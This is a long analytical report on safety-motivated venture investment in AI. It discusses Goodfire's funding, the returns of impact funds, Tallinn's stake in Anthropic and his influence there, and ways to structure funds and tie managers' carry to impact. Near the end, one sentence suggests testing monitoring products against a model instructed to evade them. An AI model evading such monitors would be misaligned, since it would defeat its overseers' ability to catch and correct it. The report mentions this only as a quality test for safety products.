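Each announcement also mentions unnamed investors, so other safety-motivated funds may have taken part, but ordinary investors led every round, including the first. If Juniper and Mythos had each written the largest cheque publicly linked to them, they would have supplied $2.5M of the $7M seed. Lightspeed or Menlo could easily have covered that. If there was a 90% chance that another investor would have replaced their money, the two funds together would have added an expected $250,000.

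Ordinary investors also didn't need a safety fund to find Goodfire. Work-Bench had known its chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had backed his previous start-up, which was unrelated to AI safety, according to the firm's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*. Anthropic joined the Series A, and Anthropic's chief executive praised Goodfire's field in the announcement. Anthropic's support was surely a stronger signal to other investors than a small fund's would have been.

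Finally, a safety-motivated investor might influence the product. At the seed stage, Goodfire presented its tools as a way to debug and edit models and named catastrophic risk among its concerns. By the Series B, it was putting more effort into training models and scientific discovery. It had used interpretability to halve an AI model's hallucinations and identify a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. This work is valuable, but much of it also makes models more useful, and there is no public evidence that a safety-motivated investor pushed for or against it.

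By February 2026, investors valued Goodfire at $1.25B. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026) lists Juniper among the existing investors who put in more money, alongside new ones such as Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt. That summer, OpenAI considered buying the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, but no deal followed. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* adds that Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. Instead, Goodfire's researchers will analyze OpenAI's models during training, share their findings mainly with OpenAI's staff, and publish some of them. Even if Goodfire's impact turns out to be large, its early safety-motivated investors might deserve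 little of the credit.

### Are safety-motivated funds redundant?

Goodfire's history supports a strong argument against safety-motivated venture funds. To earn a market return, such a fund has to choose companies that ordinary investors would also want and would therefore have funded without it. If it chooses companies that ordinary investors rightly reject, it loses money for a good cause, which a foundation could do more simply with grants.

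The growth of the market strengthens the argument. New Market Pitch counted 54 equity rounds for AI safety companies between January 2024 and May 2026, worth about $1.43B. In the first five months of 2026, about 45 investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed, took part in nine rounds, compared with about 14 investors in four rounds in the same period of 2025. The count defines AI safety broadly and covers only disclosed rounds of $300,000 or more, but it makes it hard to argue that capital is scarce.

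A fund can answer that it sees opportunities ordinary investors miss, an ability Brest and Born call *perspicacity*. They consider it the most likely way to earn a market return while also making a difference. DBL Partners, a venture firm that seeks both, writes in *Response to "When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?"* that the idea fits its experience. Brest has since become more cautious. In a later textbook chapter, quoted by the news site ImpactAlpha, he and his co-author advise skepticism about such claims, because these investors compete with many others whose success also depends on private information. He also told ImpactAlpha that firms trying to attract more money to manage have little reason to measure additionality.

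Even so, the argument is weaker for first cheques than for later rounds. Ordinary investors compete for Goodfire's Series B, but few spend months with a researcher who hasn't decided whether to start a company. Brest and Born list several frictions that keep ordinary investors away from good opportunities, and at least three apply here: poor information, small deals, and unjustified doubt that a company with a social purpose can make money. Juniper's founders and Seldon's staff may also be better than generalist investors at judging whether a tool would work against a deceptive model, which generalists don't need to know to predict sales.

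The frictions also change over time. A fund that backed safety companies in 2024 had fewer competitors than one doing so now, and its successes may have helped attract them. Brest and Born regard drawing in other investors this way as the ideal outcome. Microfinance began with grants to organizations such as Grameen Bank and moved on to cheap loans, and by 2007 investors oversubscribed the stock-market listing of Compartamos, a Mexican lender. They add that microfinance lenders may compromise their social mission as they become more attractive to investors.

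Others object to the test itself. Choi, replying to Brest and Born, argues that mainstream investors do some good whenever they move money from harmful or neutral uses to good ones. This is true if enough of them do it to change what companies pay for capital, but it doesn't help one small fund show that its cheque mattered. Speirn, drawing on the Kellogg Foundation's $100M investment portfolio, says that who the investor is can also make a difference. A founder who receives two equal offers may well prefer the one from Ralston because of his experience at Y Combinator.

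The redundancy argument is therefore convincing for popular companies after their first round, but much weaker for the first $100,000 or for products with few obvious buyers. A fund could test it by asking the founders it backed, years later, which other offers they had. No safety-motivated fund appears to have published the answers.

### Giving up return on purpose

*Concessionary capital* is money invested at an expected return below the market rate for the risk. Brest and Born describe the return the investor gives up as, in effect, a donation. Concessionary capital has investment impact almost by definition, provided the company can use the money well, because an ordinary investor would not have offered the same terms.

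A venture investor can make a concession by paying a higher price. Suppose ordinary investors would put $500,000 into a start-up through a SAFE with a $10M cap, and a safety-motivated fund accepts a $15M cap. The fund gets 3.3% of the company instead of 5%. If the company sells for $100M and no later round has shrunk the stake, the fund receives $3.3M instead of $5M, and the founders and other shareholders keep the difference. A fund can also make a concession by waiting longer for its return. It might wait twelve years for a company that has few customers now but that governments will eventually need, which could be the case for a company that verifies where AI chips are.

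Some concessions are hidden. A fund that spends three months studying a tiny company may earn a normal return on its shares but still lose money after the cost of that work. Concessions can also do harm. Brest and Born warn that subsidies can hide inefficiency and crowd out healthy competition. For example, cheap capital might keep a mediocre monitoring company in business and make it harder for a better one to win customers.

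Limited partners have to agree to such concessions, and many can't easily do that, so it matters which ones are willing and how much return they have given up.

### What impact funds have earned

*Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) compares 159 impact funds, which explicitly aimed at both a financial return and a wider benefit, with 4,500 traditional venture and growth funds. All of them started between 1995 and 2014. The average internal rate of return (IRR), an annual rate that accounts for when money goes in and comes out, was 3.7% for impact funds and 11.6% for traditional ones. The medians were much closer, at 6.4% and 7.4%. A few funds with very high returns from the dot-com boom pull up the traditional average, and there were hardly any impact funds at that time. With controls for industry, starting year, geography and the fund's place in its manager's series, impact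 funds still earned 4.7 percentage points less a year.

Over ten years, a dollar grows to $3.00 at 11.6% a year and to $1.95 at 6.9%. Accepting the lower return is equivalent to giving away about 35 cents of each dollar at the start and investing the rest at 11.6%.

Investors who earned a low return may not have knowingly accepted it, so Barber and colleagues examined which funds about 3,500 investors chose from those raising money in the same year. They estimated the return that investors could have expected from each fund, using only information available at the time, and found that investors would give up 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points of expected return a year for a fund with an impact aim. Development organizations, banks, insurers and public pension funds were among the most willing to do so, and foundations were slightly willing in some versions of the calculation. Investors subject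 to legal limits on nonfinancial aims, such as those in the US law on private pensions, were less willing.

*The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds* (Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau, 2022 draft) examines whether impact funds do worse after allowing for risk. It covers 94 funds with cash flows between 1999 and 2017. Data for 48 of them came directly from the funds' own accounts. The paper compares what the funds paid out with what the same money would have earned in the stock market, adjusted for *beta*, or how strongly an investment rises and falls with the market.

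Impact funds had a lower beta than venture funds. After adjusting for market risk, they fell short of the stock market by $0.45 for every dollar invested, while US venture funds fell short by $0.44. Funds of the same type and starting year and of similar size fell short by $0.31, but the difference between them and the impact funds was not statistically significant. The published version, Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2024), *The risk and return of impact investing funds*, also reports the lower beta. Alternative Credit Investor's *Private market impact fund performance akin to venture capital* (2024) describes the returns as on par with traditional venture capital.

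The two studies can be reconciled, because an LP could have received less from an impact fund and still have received a fair return for the risk. Barber and colleagues measured returns without adjusting for beta, and included every fund that stated both a financial and a social aim. Jeffers and colleagues included only funds seeking market returns, and found that venture funds had earned much of their money by taking market risk while share prices were rising.

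Industry figures also point to modest returns. New Private Markets' *The death of the impact benchmark* reports data from the investment adviser Cambridge Associates. Impact funds launched between 1998 and 2004 returned 6.9% a year, compared with 8.1% for conventional funds. Impact funds raised between 2005 and 2020 returned 5.4% after fees, roughly the same as public markets. But Jeffers and colleagues cite research on one large impact investor that beat the market by 15% over nearly seven decades.

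### Why AI safety funds may be different

The impact funds in these studies invested very differently from a fund that buys shares in San Francisco software companies during an AI boom, so their results are weak evidence about such a fund. In Barber and colleagues' sample, only 6% of impact funds focused on information technology, compared with 45% of traditional funds. Of the impact funds, 43% aimed to reduce poverty and 23% concentrated on Africa. The AI fund's companies probably rise and fall with the rest of the AI market, so it may not have the low beta that made impact funds look better.

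Economic theory suggests that a fund limited to certain companies should not beat one free to choose any, at least when markets work well. A limited fund can still do better by luck. One that bought only AI safety companies in 2024 invested shortly before large investors entered the field, and newer funds have to pay the higher prices that followed. A single stake can also outweigh the rest of a portfolio. Macroscopic's early investment in Anthropic may have earned more than a whole portfolio of assurance start-ups would, but a frontier lab's growth is not evidence of the returns on safety products.

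Barber and colleagues also found, from small samples, that investors gave up the most return for funds focused on the environment, poverty, or women and minorities. They found no reliable evidence that investors gave up return for funds that financed small businesses or social infrastructure such as health care and schools. The researchers suggest that investors pay more for public goods than for things that could be profitable. If so, LPs might accept a lower return from a fund that backs work on preventing catastrophes but expect the full market return from one that backs companies selling compliance tools.

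No safety-motivated fund appears to have published its returns. Venture funds rarely do. US public pension funds often have to disclose what they earn from the funds they invest in, but none of the publicly known backers of safety-motivated funds is a public pension fund. The evidence available to outsiders is mostly the estimated value of stakes that haven't been sold. A 1% stake in Goodfire would have been worth $12.5M at the February 2026 price, nearly as much as Mythos's $14M first fund, but Mythos hasn't disclosed its stake and couldn't turn it into cash until a sale or a listing. Mozilla Ventures announced its fund in 2022 and Mythos in 2023. If they last the usual ten years, their final results will come in about 2032 and 2033, or later if they are extended.

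## Investing in frontier labs in order to influence them

Some safety-motivated investors buy shares in frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. This is harder to justify than backing a company that monitors or audits AI, because the money pays for the technology that worries the investor. Jaan Tallinn has defended the practice most openly. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he put more than $100M into more than 100 start-ups in the hope of steering AI toward safety. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and he led Anthropic's first funding round.

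His case has three premises. An investor gets a voice in the company. The money displaces money from people who care less about safety. And the investor can spend the gains on safety work, which ordinary shareholders rarely do. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Manifold, he gave the first two as his reasons and added that he stays a small investor because he tries not to speed the companies up.

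Displacement depends on at least one of the other two premises. Replacing a shareholder who is indifferent to safety with one who is worried about it changes nothing unless the company listens to the new shareholder or the new shareholder makes better use of the profits.

### Anthropic's early investors

Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. He had doubts even then. He told Semafor that a safety-focused lab was a good thing, but that another lab was also "proliferation", since it could make the others move faster.

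The first round, in 2021, raised $124M. Besides Tallinn, the investors included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures. About a year later, a second round raised $580M. Sam Bankman-Fried led it with $500M from his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which received non-voting shares. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its administrators later sold the shares to repay creditors.

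The table compares those rounds with the money that came later. The later figures are from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| First round, 2021 | $124M |
| Second round, about a year later | $580M, of which FTX $500M |
| Amazon | at least $13B, and up to $20B more agreed |
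| Google | up to $40B committed |
| Stock-market listing, November 2026 | $81.3B, plus $26B sold privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141B by the time it filed to list its shares. The first two rounds made up 0.5% of that. If Tallinn and the others displaced any money, they did so only at the start.

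### Did the early investors gain a voice?

Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because, he later said, he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Moskovitz funds. Muehlhauser served on the board until 2024, so the early investors had at least one director who shared their concerns, though what he changed there is not public.

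The first visible test came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced training for six months. Anthropic and the other labs that Tallinn had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn concluded that "Plan A failed". He complained that people at the labs were worried in private but avoided any public step to address the worry. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power used in training.

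Stopping work is about the hardest thing an investor can ask of a company, so the refusal doesn't rule out influence on smaller matters. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was much more careful than the other labs. He said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it neglected safety, so they might have waited regardless of who invested.

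He later claimed even less influence. In the 2024 interview he said he didn't try telling Amodei to stop, because it wouldn't work. In April 2026, again on Manifold, the host asked whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, and he answered, "Not directly." He said that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as the company grew, and that events now moved too fast to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He added that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. An investor in his position has good reason to claim credit for a popular decision, which makes his denial more believable.

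His preference for small investments probably contributed to this. A small investment does little to speed a lab up, but it also gives the lab little reason to listen to the investor. Tallinn did lead Anthropic's first round, so his best chance to negotiate terms came then, while the company still needed the money.

Buying Anthropic stock gives an investor even less influence now that the company is listed. Since the listing, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, so a safety-motivated fund could buy billions of dollars' worth of stock and still lose every contested vote. An independent trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still keep their say in how the joint share votes, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

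The same rules restrain investors who don't care about safety, so there is less to gain from displacing them. Amazon and Google do have leverage that a small, mission-driven shareholder lacks, because a lab can't easily ignore the companies that supply its computers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110B on Amazon's cloud services and about $114.5B on Google's over the next seven to ten years.

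### The 2026 policy change

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. It removed the commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a decision that would matter more than almost any other to an investor who bought shares to support a careful lab. Under the new version, Anthropic would hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

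Little is known about what the early investors thought of it. In his April interview, two months later, Tallinn discussed Anthropic at length but didn't mention the change, and the interviewers didn't ask. He did say that no lab can slow the race alone, because a company that slows down drops out while the others continue. A lab might give that reason for removing such a commitment, but Tallinn was talking about labs in general, and he has supported calls for a pause that would apply to all of them. He also praised Anthropic for holding back Mythos, and hoped that its restraint would take some pressure off its rivals. Neither these remarks nor his silence about the new policy shows whether he approved of it.

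Anthropic's own statements since then are hard to reconcile. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

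Investors who rely on the listing-day promise should remember that Anthropic had made the earlier one in a formal written policy.

### Would Anthropic have found the money anyway?

In a later online exchange with critics, Tallinn said they were wrong to assume that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money. He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that venture firms would probably have funded Anthropic from the start otherwise, perhaps at a higher valuation. He suspected that the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy.

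One critic first replied that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz, then conceded that ordinary investors could probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars even in the year before ChatGPT. Tallinn conceded that being able to point to sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure.

An investor usually hopes for additionality. Tallinn instead hopes that his money makes no difference to how fast the lab grows and a large difference to who owns it. Let q be the chance that ordinary investors would have supplied the same money, D the good done by having a worried shareholder instead of an indifferent one, and H the harm done by adding one more frontier lab. The expected effect is

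q × D − (1 − q) × H.

If the extra lab does ten times as much harm as the better shareholder does good, q must be above about 91% for the investment to help. If it does twice as much, q must be above about 67%. Someone who thinks Anthropic has made the whole field safer will set H below zero and approve of the investment whatever q is. So people who disagree about whether to invest are largely disagreeing about whether Anthropic should exist.

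Tallinn's account of the race gives a reason to think that H is positive. In 2026 he recalled that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had planned to build a comfortable lead and then use it to make AI safe. The plan failed, he said, once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed and several labs were close together. OpenAI and xAI would have spoiled it even without Anthropic, so Anthropic deserves only part of the blame. But Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and he feared this harm at the time.

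Safe Superintelligence is good evidence that founders with a safety purpose can raise money from ordinary investors. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started the lab with two co-founders in June 2024. It announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until it had built one. Within three months it had raised $1B from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and other venture firms, eight times what Anthropic raised in its first round. In 2025, investors valued it at $32B.

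This is weaker evidence about 2021, when AI attracted far less capital. But it shows that ordinary investors will back a lab that promises to put off revenue for years, if they believe in the founder. A lab funded this way has fewer sympathetic owners to support it when it needs another large sum and investors start asking about sales. Anthropic's sympathetic first investors only delayed that pressure, since Amazon and Google soon invested far more than they had.

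### Investors who reason alike, and one who refused

An investor may be right that someone else would have supplied the money and still belong to a group without which the lab would have struggled. Tallinn said this criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. He noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, like him, roughly follow a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. If all such people had refused to invest, and had also discouraged researchers from joining, Anthropic could have lost much of its early support. The critic who raised this point acknowledged that the founders would have resented this, and that safety advocates would have lost both the investment gains and any influence over the lab.

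Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on digital money and decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or its views on safety, or to take part personally in something he judged to increase the risk of human extinction. He also expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

Tallinn presented Dai's refusal as an example of choosing for a whole group, but Dai said he had not reasoned that way. He doubts that human decisions are linked closely enough for the theory to apply, because people differ in their values, risk tolerance and judgment of others' intentions. He relied instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. If Dai is right, Tallinn has less reason to worry that he is also choosing for everyone else.

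Dai's own reasons are harder for Tallinn to answer, because they don't depend on whether someone else would have invested instead. Even a replaceable investor signals approval of the company and gains a financial interest in it. Tallinn agreed that signaling approval was a problem. He had hesitated over it and discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who first persuaded him that AI was dangerous. But he doesn't find it obvious that the world would be better if he had refused to invest.

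Owning shares has not kept Tallinn from criticizing Anthropic in public. In 2023 he told Semafor that he wasn't sure Anthropic, or anyone else, should be building such systems. One of his critics wanted him to publish his concerns about a lab before investing, so that engineers thinking of working there would know what to watch for. Even an investor with little boardroom influence could do that.

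Tallinn admits that he can't be sure whether his investments in AI do good or harm, a problem he calls "sign uncertainty". Outside AI, he can hardly remember worrying that a start-up might do more harm than good. He thinks this helps explain why so many venture investors dismiss the gravest risks of AI. Experience has led them to believe that new companies nearly always do good, and a fund manager who doubted it would find it harder to raise money.

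### Spending the gains on safety

If the investor has little influence over the lab, most of the good has to come from donating the gains. Tallinn argues that he will have more to give if AI develops quickly, which is also when safety work will need the money most.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Shares in a lab return ten times the money if progress is fast and the original sum if it is slow. An ordinary investment has the same average return, 5.5 times the money, but returns that amount either way. If the proceeds are donated, and a donated dollar does three units of good when progress is fast and one when it is slow, each dollar invested in the lab does 0.5 × 10 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 15.5 units on average, compared with 0.5 × 5.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5.5 × 1 = 11 for the ordinary investment. The lab shares do 41% more good, before subtracting any harm from having funded the lab.

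The advantage disappears if AI progress is so fast that the investor can't sell the shares until the money is useless. The lab investment then does only 0.5 units. Tallinn concedes that his policy doesn't work well in that case, and he called the difficulty of selling a big constraint on his giving. Grants from the fund that handles about half of his giving still grew from $16M in 2022 to $41M in 2024.

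Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 removes much of this obstacle. It raised a record $81.3B by selling shares at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. The shares opened at $111.50, raising the larger figure to about $2 trillion before the price slipped.

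Most existing holders, including early investors, can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days, and those who own more than 0.5% may have to wait up to a year. The size of Tallinn's stake isn't public. In the April interview, the host cited an AI model's estimate of $10B, which he warned could be totally wrong, and Tallinn didn't confirm it.

The founders hold much more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts each founder's stake at about 240 million shares, and all seven have pledged to give 80% of their holdings to philanthropy, or about $112B at the offer price. Giving away 5% of that a year would come to $5.6B, 40 times what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field, spent on technical AI safety research in 2025. Some employees have also promised shares, which Anthropic has said it will match.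 But the founders' pledges are not legally binding, and they cover philanthropy of every kind. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that later became curable, may well want to spend a good part of his share on medicine.

Anthropic has also issued about 847 million shares, worth $70B at the offer price, to a public benefit subsidiary that it wholly owns. How that money is spent will depend directly on Anthropic.

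### Will the money favor the company?

Many people who follow AI safety expect these donations to favor Anthropic's view of the problem. They think the money will go to technical research done alongside the labs, and little to campaigns for strict regulation or for stopping the most advanced AI work. Organizations that hope for such grants may also become careful about what they say.

Owning shares in a lab gives donors a financial incentive not to support laws that would lower the share price. Suppose a donor with $1B of Anthropic shares is asked to support a campaign that has a 10% chance of producing a law that would cut the share price by 30%. Supporting it would reduce the donor's future giving by an average of 0.1 × 0.3 × $1B = $30M, on top of the grant itself. Selling the shares first and buying something else would avoid this loss, but it wouldn't change the donor's opinions, and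 people who spent years at Anthropic probably believe in its approach.

The AI safety field already depends on a few rich people with ties to AI companies. In early 2025, over half of its philanthropic funding came from Moskovitz's foundation, and Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors. New donors could make the field less dependent on one funder's judgment, provided they don't all think alike. Someone will also have to examine their grants, and by one estimate only 30 to 60 people in the world do that work seriously in this field.

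Tallinn is the best counterexample to the worry about bias. While he owned Anthropic shares, the institute he co-founded called for the 2023 pause and later for a halt to the race toward superintelligence until the public and scientists support building it. By 2026 he was focusing on building public demand for rules on AI companies. Unlike the founders, though, he doesn't run a lab. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic would accept a slowdown that applied to the whole industry, so a founder could fund a campaign for one without contradicting the company's position.

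## How the funds themselves are structured and governed

How much profit a fund manager may give up for safety depends on who supplied the money and what they agreed to. Jaan Tallinn can pass up a profit without asking anyone when he invests his own money. Other safety-motivated investors answer to limited partners who expect a return, or to a charity's board and donors.

### Three ways to organize the money

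SAIF and Juniper Ventures look like conventional venture funds with an added safety purpose. Private Equity International's *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* lists Geoff Ralston as SAIF's founder and Michael and Nick Ralston as partners. Neither firm has published its agreement with its limited partners, so the size of the carry is unknown.

Juniper has disclosed more about its backers. The certification company DNV committed $2.5M to Juniper's second fund after they had worked together for six months on AI safety and industrial AI. That is enough for five of Juniper's usual $500,000 cheques, before fees. DNV's announcement includes no target return or safety conditions. Ordinary limited partners don't vote on individual investments, so DNV probably couldn't block one that threatened its certification business.

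Halcyon raises money through a nonprofit, Halcyon Futures, whose donors expect nothing back, and a venture fund, Halcyon Ventures, whose limited partners expect a return. Mike McCormick founded both, and the notes to a 2025 podcast interview, *Mike Mccormick*, describe the order as "nonprofit first, fund second". According to the grant directory Granted AI, Halcyon provides seed funding, finds co-founders and joins boards, and its fund has invested in at least 13 companies.

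Halcyon has not made public how it splits the fund's carry. If the nonprofit receives it, a successful investment pays for more grants. If the managers receive it, donors may be helping to build companies whose profits go to the people running the charity. Founders Pledge's *Pledge Ventures* is explicit about its split. It backs later-stage companies whose leaders have pledged to give to charity, and it donates 85% of its carry and up to half of its management fees to Founders Pledge. Under the terms of the example $50M fund, which earns $25M in carry and $10M in fees, the charity would get $21.25M of the carry and up to $5M of the fees.

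A charity can also run the venture fund itself. The Hustle's *Nonprofit VC funds, explained* describes funds that have donors instead of LPs and reinvest whatever they earn. Seldon's fundraising through Manifund worked similarly, since the backer's returns stay in an account on the platform.

Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit that invests its own assets, so it has no limited partners. It can hold shares for longer than a ten-year fund and spend the gains on grants. Its Idealist profile lists a team of 14 in Basel. No outsider has a contractual right to object to a particular deal, although regulators can step in if a charity misuses its money.

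| | SAIF and Juniper | Halcyon | Macroscopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the money | LPs | donors to the nonprofit, LPs in the fund | the nonprofit itself |
| Who decides | the fund's managers | the nonprofit's leaders for grants, the fund's managers for investments | the nonprofit's board and staff |
| Who receives the gains | LPs, and managers through carry | LPs, and whoever holds the carry | the nonprofit |
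| Who can object | LPs, within their agreement | the nonprofit's board, and LPs within their agreement | the board and regulators |

### When a US foundation may invest for a purpose

US tax law allows private foundations to invest in companies as part of their charitable work through program-related investments (PRIs), which must meet three conditions. The main purpose must be charitable, earning income or a gain must not be a significant purpose, and the investment must not serve lobbying or election campaigns. Under Treasury regulations, one relevant factor for the second condition is whether investors who cared only about profit would probably have accepted the same terms. A large profit afterwards does not by itself disqualify the investment.

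A program-related investment (PRI) counts toward the roughly 5% of investment assets that the law generally requires a private foundation to pay out each year. If the money comes back, the foundation has to spend it again. A PRI is also exempt from the tax on investments risky enough to endanger a foundation's charitable purpose.

A foundation has a good argument for treating a SAFE investment as a PRI if it accepts a $15M cap when ordinary investors would insist on $10M. The argument is much weaker if the foundation invests at the $10M cap alongside them.

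Foundations can also buy shares with their endowments. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that in 2024 the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation spent $7.5M on Anthropic shares from the FTX bankruptcy. The money came from their standard investment pools, and they made no agreement with Anthropic about the money's purpose. They bought the shares in an $884M auction alongside ordinary investors, so they would have had trouble calling the purchase a program-related investment. The IRS said in 2015 that foundation managers investing endowment money may consider an investment's charitable purpose and need not always choose the highest return.

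Foundations' approval procedures can be too slow for an auction. Omidyar's Mike Kubzansky called nearly a dozen foundation heads. Some were interested but couldn't get approval before the auction closed. A couple withdrew because they doubted the purchase would have any impact, and Kubzansky recalled them asking, "What do they need our money for?"

### Writing the purpose into the fund

A *mandate clause* limits what a manager may buy, but how strict it is depends on how its terms are defined. Juniper's founders count energy and computing hardware as AI assurance, so under their definition a fund that invests only in AI assurance could buy both.

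The European Investment Fund (EIF) puts public money into venture funds. Under its *InvestEU Equity Term Sheet*, a manager must name the fund's target areas and invest at least twice the EIF's invested money in them, with this minimum capped at 80% of everything the fund invests. If a fund invests €40M and €8M of that comes from the EIF, at least €16M must go to the target areas. A foundation that cares about AI safety could use the same clause. If it supplied a fifth of the money, the fund would have to put at least two fifths of its investments into safety companies, and the manager could invest the rest more freely. The clause sets only the amount, so investing in a weak safety company would count as much as investing in a good one.

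*Exclusions* are easier to check. The same term sheet bars investments in illegal businesses and ones that break the EIF's exclusion policy. An AI fund could exclude fully autonomous weapons, as Ralston does, or companies that train frontier models. Exclusions don't help a manager choose between two permitted companies when one has much more capability spillover.

An *impact committee* can make that choice, or advise on it. Its usefulness depends on whether it can veto a deal and whether its members depend on the manager for their jobs. Many venture funds also have an LP advisory committee, in which a few LPs review matters such as conflicts of interest. LPs can't take over the manager's work, because an investor who helps run a fund may become liable for its debts.

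*LP consent* requirements make a fund's purpose harder to change. SAIF moved toward catastrophic risks after its launch, which a broad fund agreement would allow. If an agreement limited the fund to particular products, the manager would need the LPs' consent for a similar move. That would protect LPs who joined for one cause, but it would make it harder for the manager to respond to new dangers.

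### Making the manager's pay depend on impact

The EIF also asks the social impact funds it backs to make their carry depend on social results. Its *Growing positive social impact* (2022) describes the method. When a fund invests in a company, its manager chooses one to five impact indicators and sets a target and a weight for each. For a food-sharing app, the indicators might be tonnes of food saved, active users and the number of times people share food. The company's impact multiple is the weighted average of each result divided by its target. The fund's multiple is the average across its companies, weighted by the money invested in each.

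The manager keeps all the carry if the fund's multiple is above 0.8, 50% to 100% of it if the multiple is between 0.6 and 0.8, and none if the multiple is below 0.6.

The Coalition for Impact in Venture's *Impact accountability in venture capital* (2024), a handbook from venture firms that use the method, gives an example with three equal investments. One company reaches 75% of its target, one reaches none of it and one reaches 150%, so the fund's multiple is (0.75 + 0 + 1.5) ÷ 3 = 0.75. If the manager's share rises evenly as the multiple goes from 0.6 to 0.8, the manager keeps 87.5%.

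The amounts below show the scheme applied to the example fund's $25M of carry. Some funds make only part of the carry depend on impact. Ali reports that the EIF wants green technology funds to link at least 30% of carry to impact (*EIF expects green tech VCs to link at least 30% of carry*, 2025).

| Fund's impact multiple | Carry kept if all of it depends on impact | Carry kept if 30% depends on impact |
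|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0 | $17.5M |
| 0.6 | $12.5M | $21.25M |
| 0.7 | $18.75M | $23.1M |
| 0.75 | $21.9M | $24.1M |
| above 0.8 | $25M | $25M |

Even the 30% version can change a manager's decision. Suppose a fund's multiple is just above 0.8, and its manager could sell a company early for an extra $10M, but the sale would end the company's safety work and lower the multiple to 0.6. The extra proceeds would raise the carry to $27M, but the manager would keep only 85% of it, or about $23M. The sale would have to bring in about $22M extra, rather than $10M, before the manager came out ahead. Above 0.8, however, the manager earns nothing for additional impact and can give some up without losing money.

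The forfeited carry normally goes to a charity or another third party. If it went to the LPs, they would profit whenever the fund missed its targets.

Setting the targets is harder than the arithmetic. ETF Partners, one of the handbook's contributors, invested in DeepSea, whose software helps ships use less fuel, and set a target of 30 million kilometres sailed with the software. DeepSea reached 25.6 million in 2022, about 85% of the target. A Japanese company then bought DeepSea within three years of the investment, sooner than ETF Partners had expected. The sale was a commercial success, but it ended the investment before DeepSea had met the target.

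Kilometres also rise with sales, so the target measures little that revenue doesn't. An AI fund would make the same mistake if it measured a monitoring company by its number of customers. Astanor, another contributor, gave a food company targets that don't follow from its business plan, including an environmental assessment of the product and an outside expert's approval of its production method. Similarly, a monitoring company might have to show an independent tester that its product catches a model instructed to evade it.

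The method also can't record harm. A multiple can't fall below zero, so a company that made AI more dangerous would score the same as one that achieved nothing. Under the handbook, managers should consider negative effects, but the calculation doesn't subtract them. An AI fund would need to subtract capability spillover.

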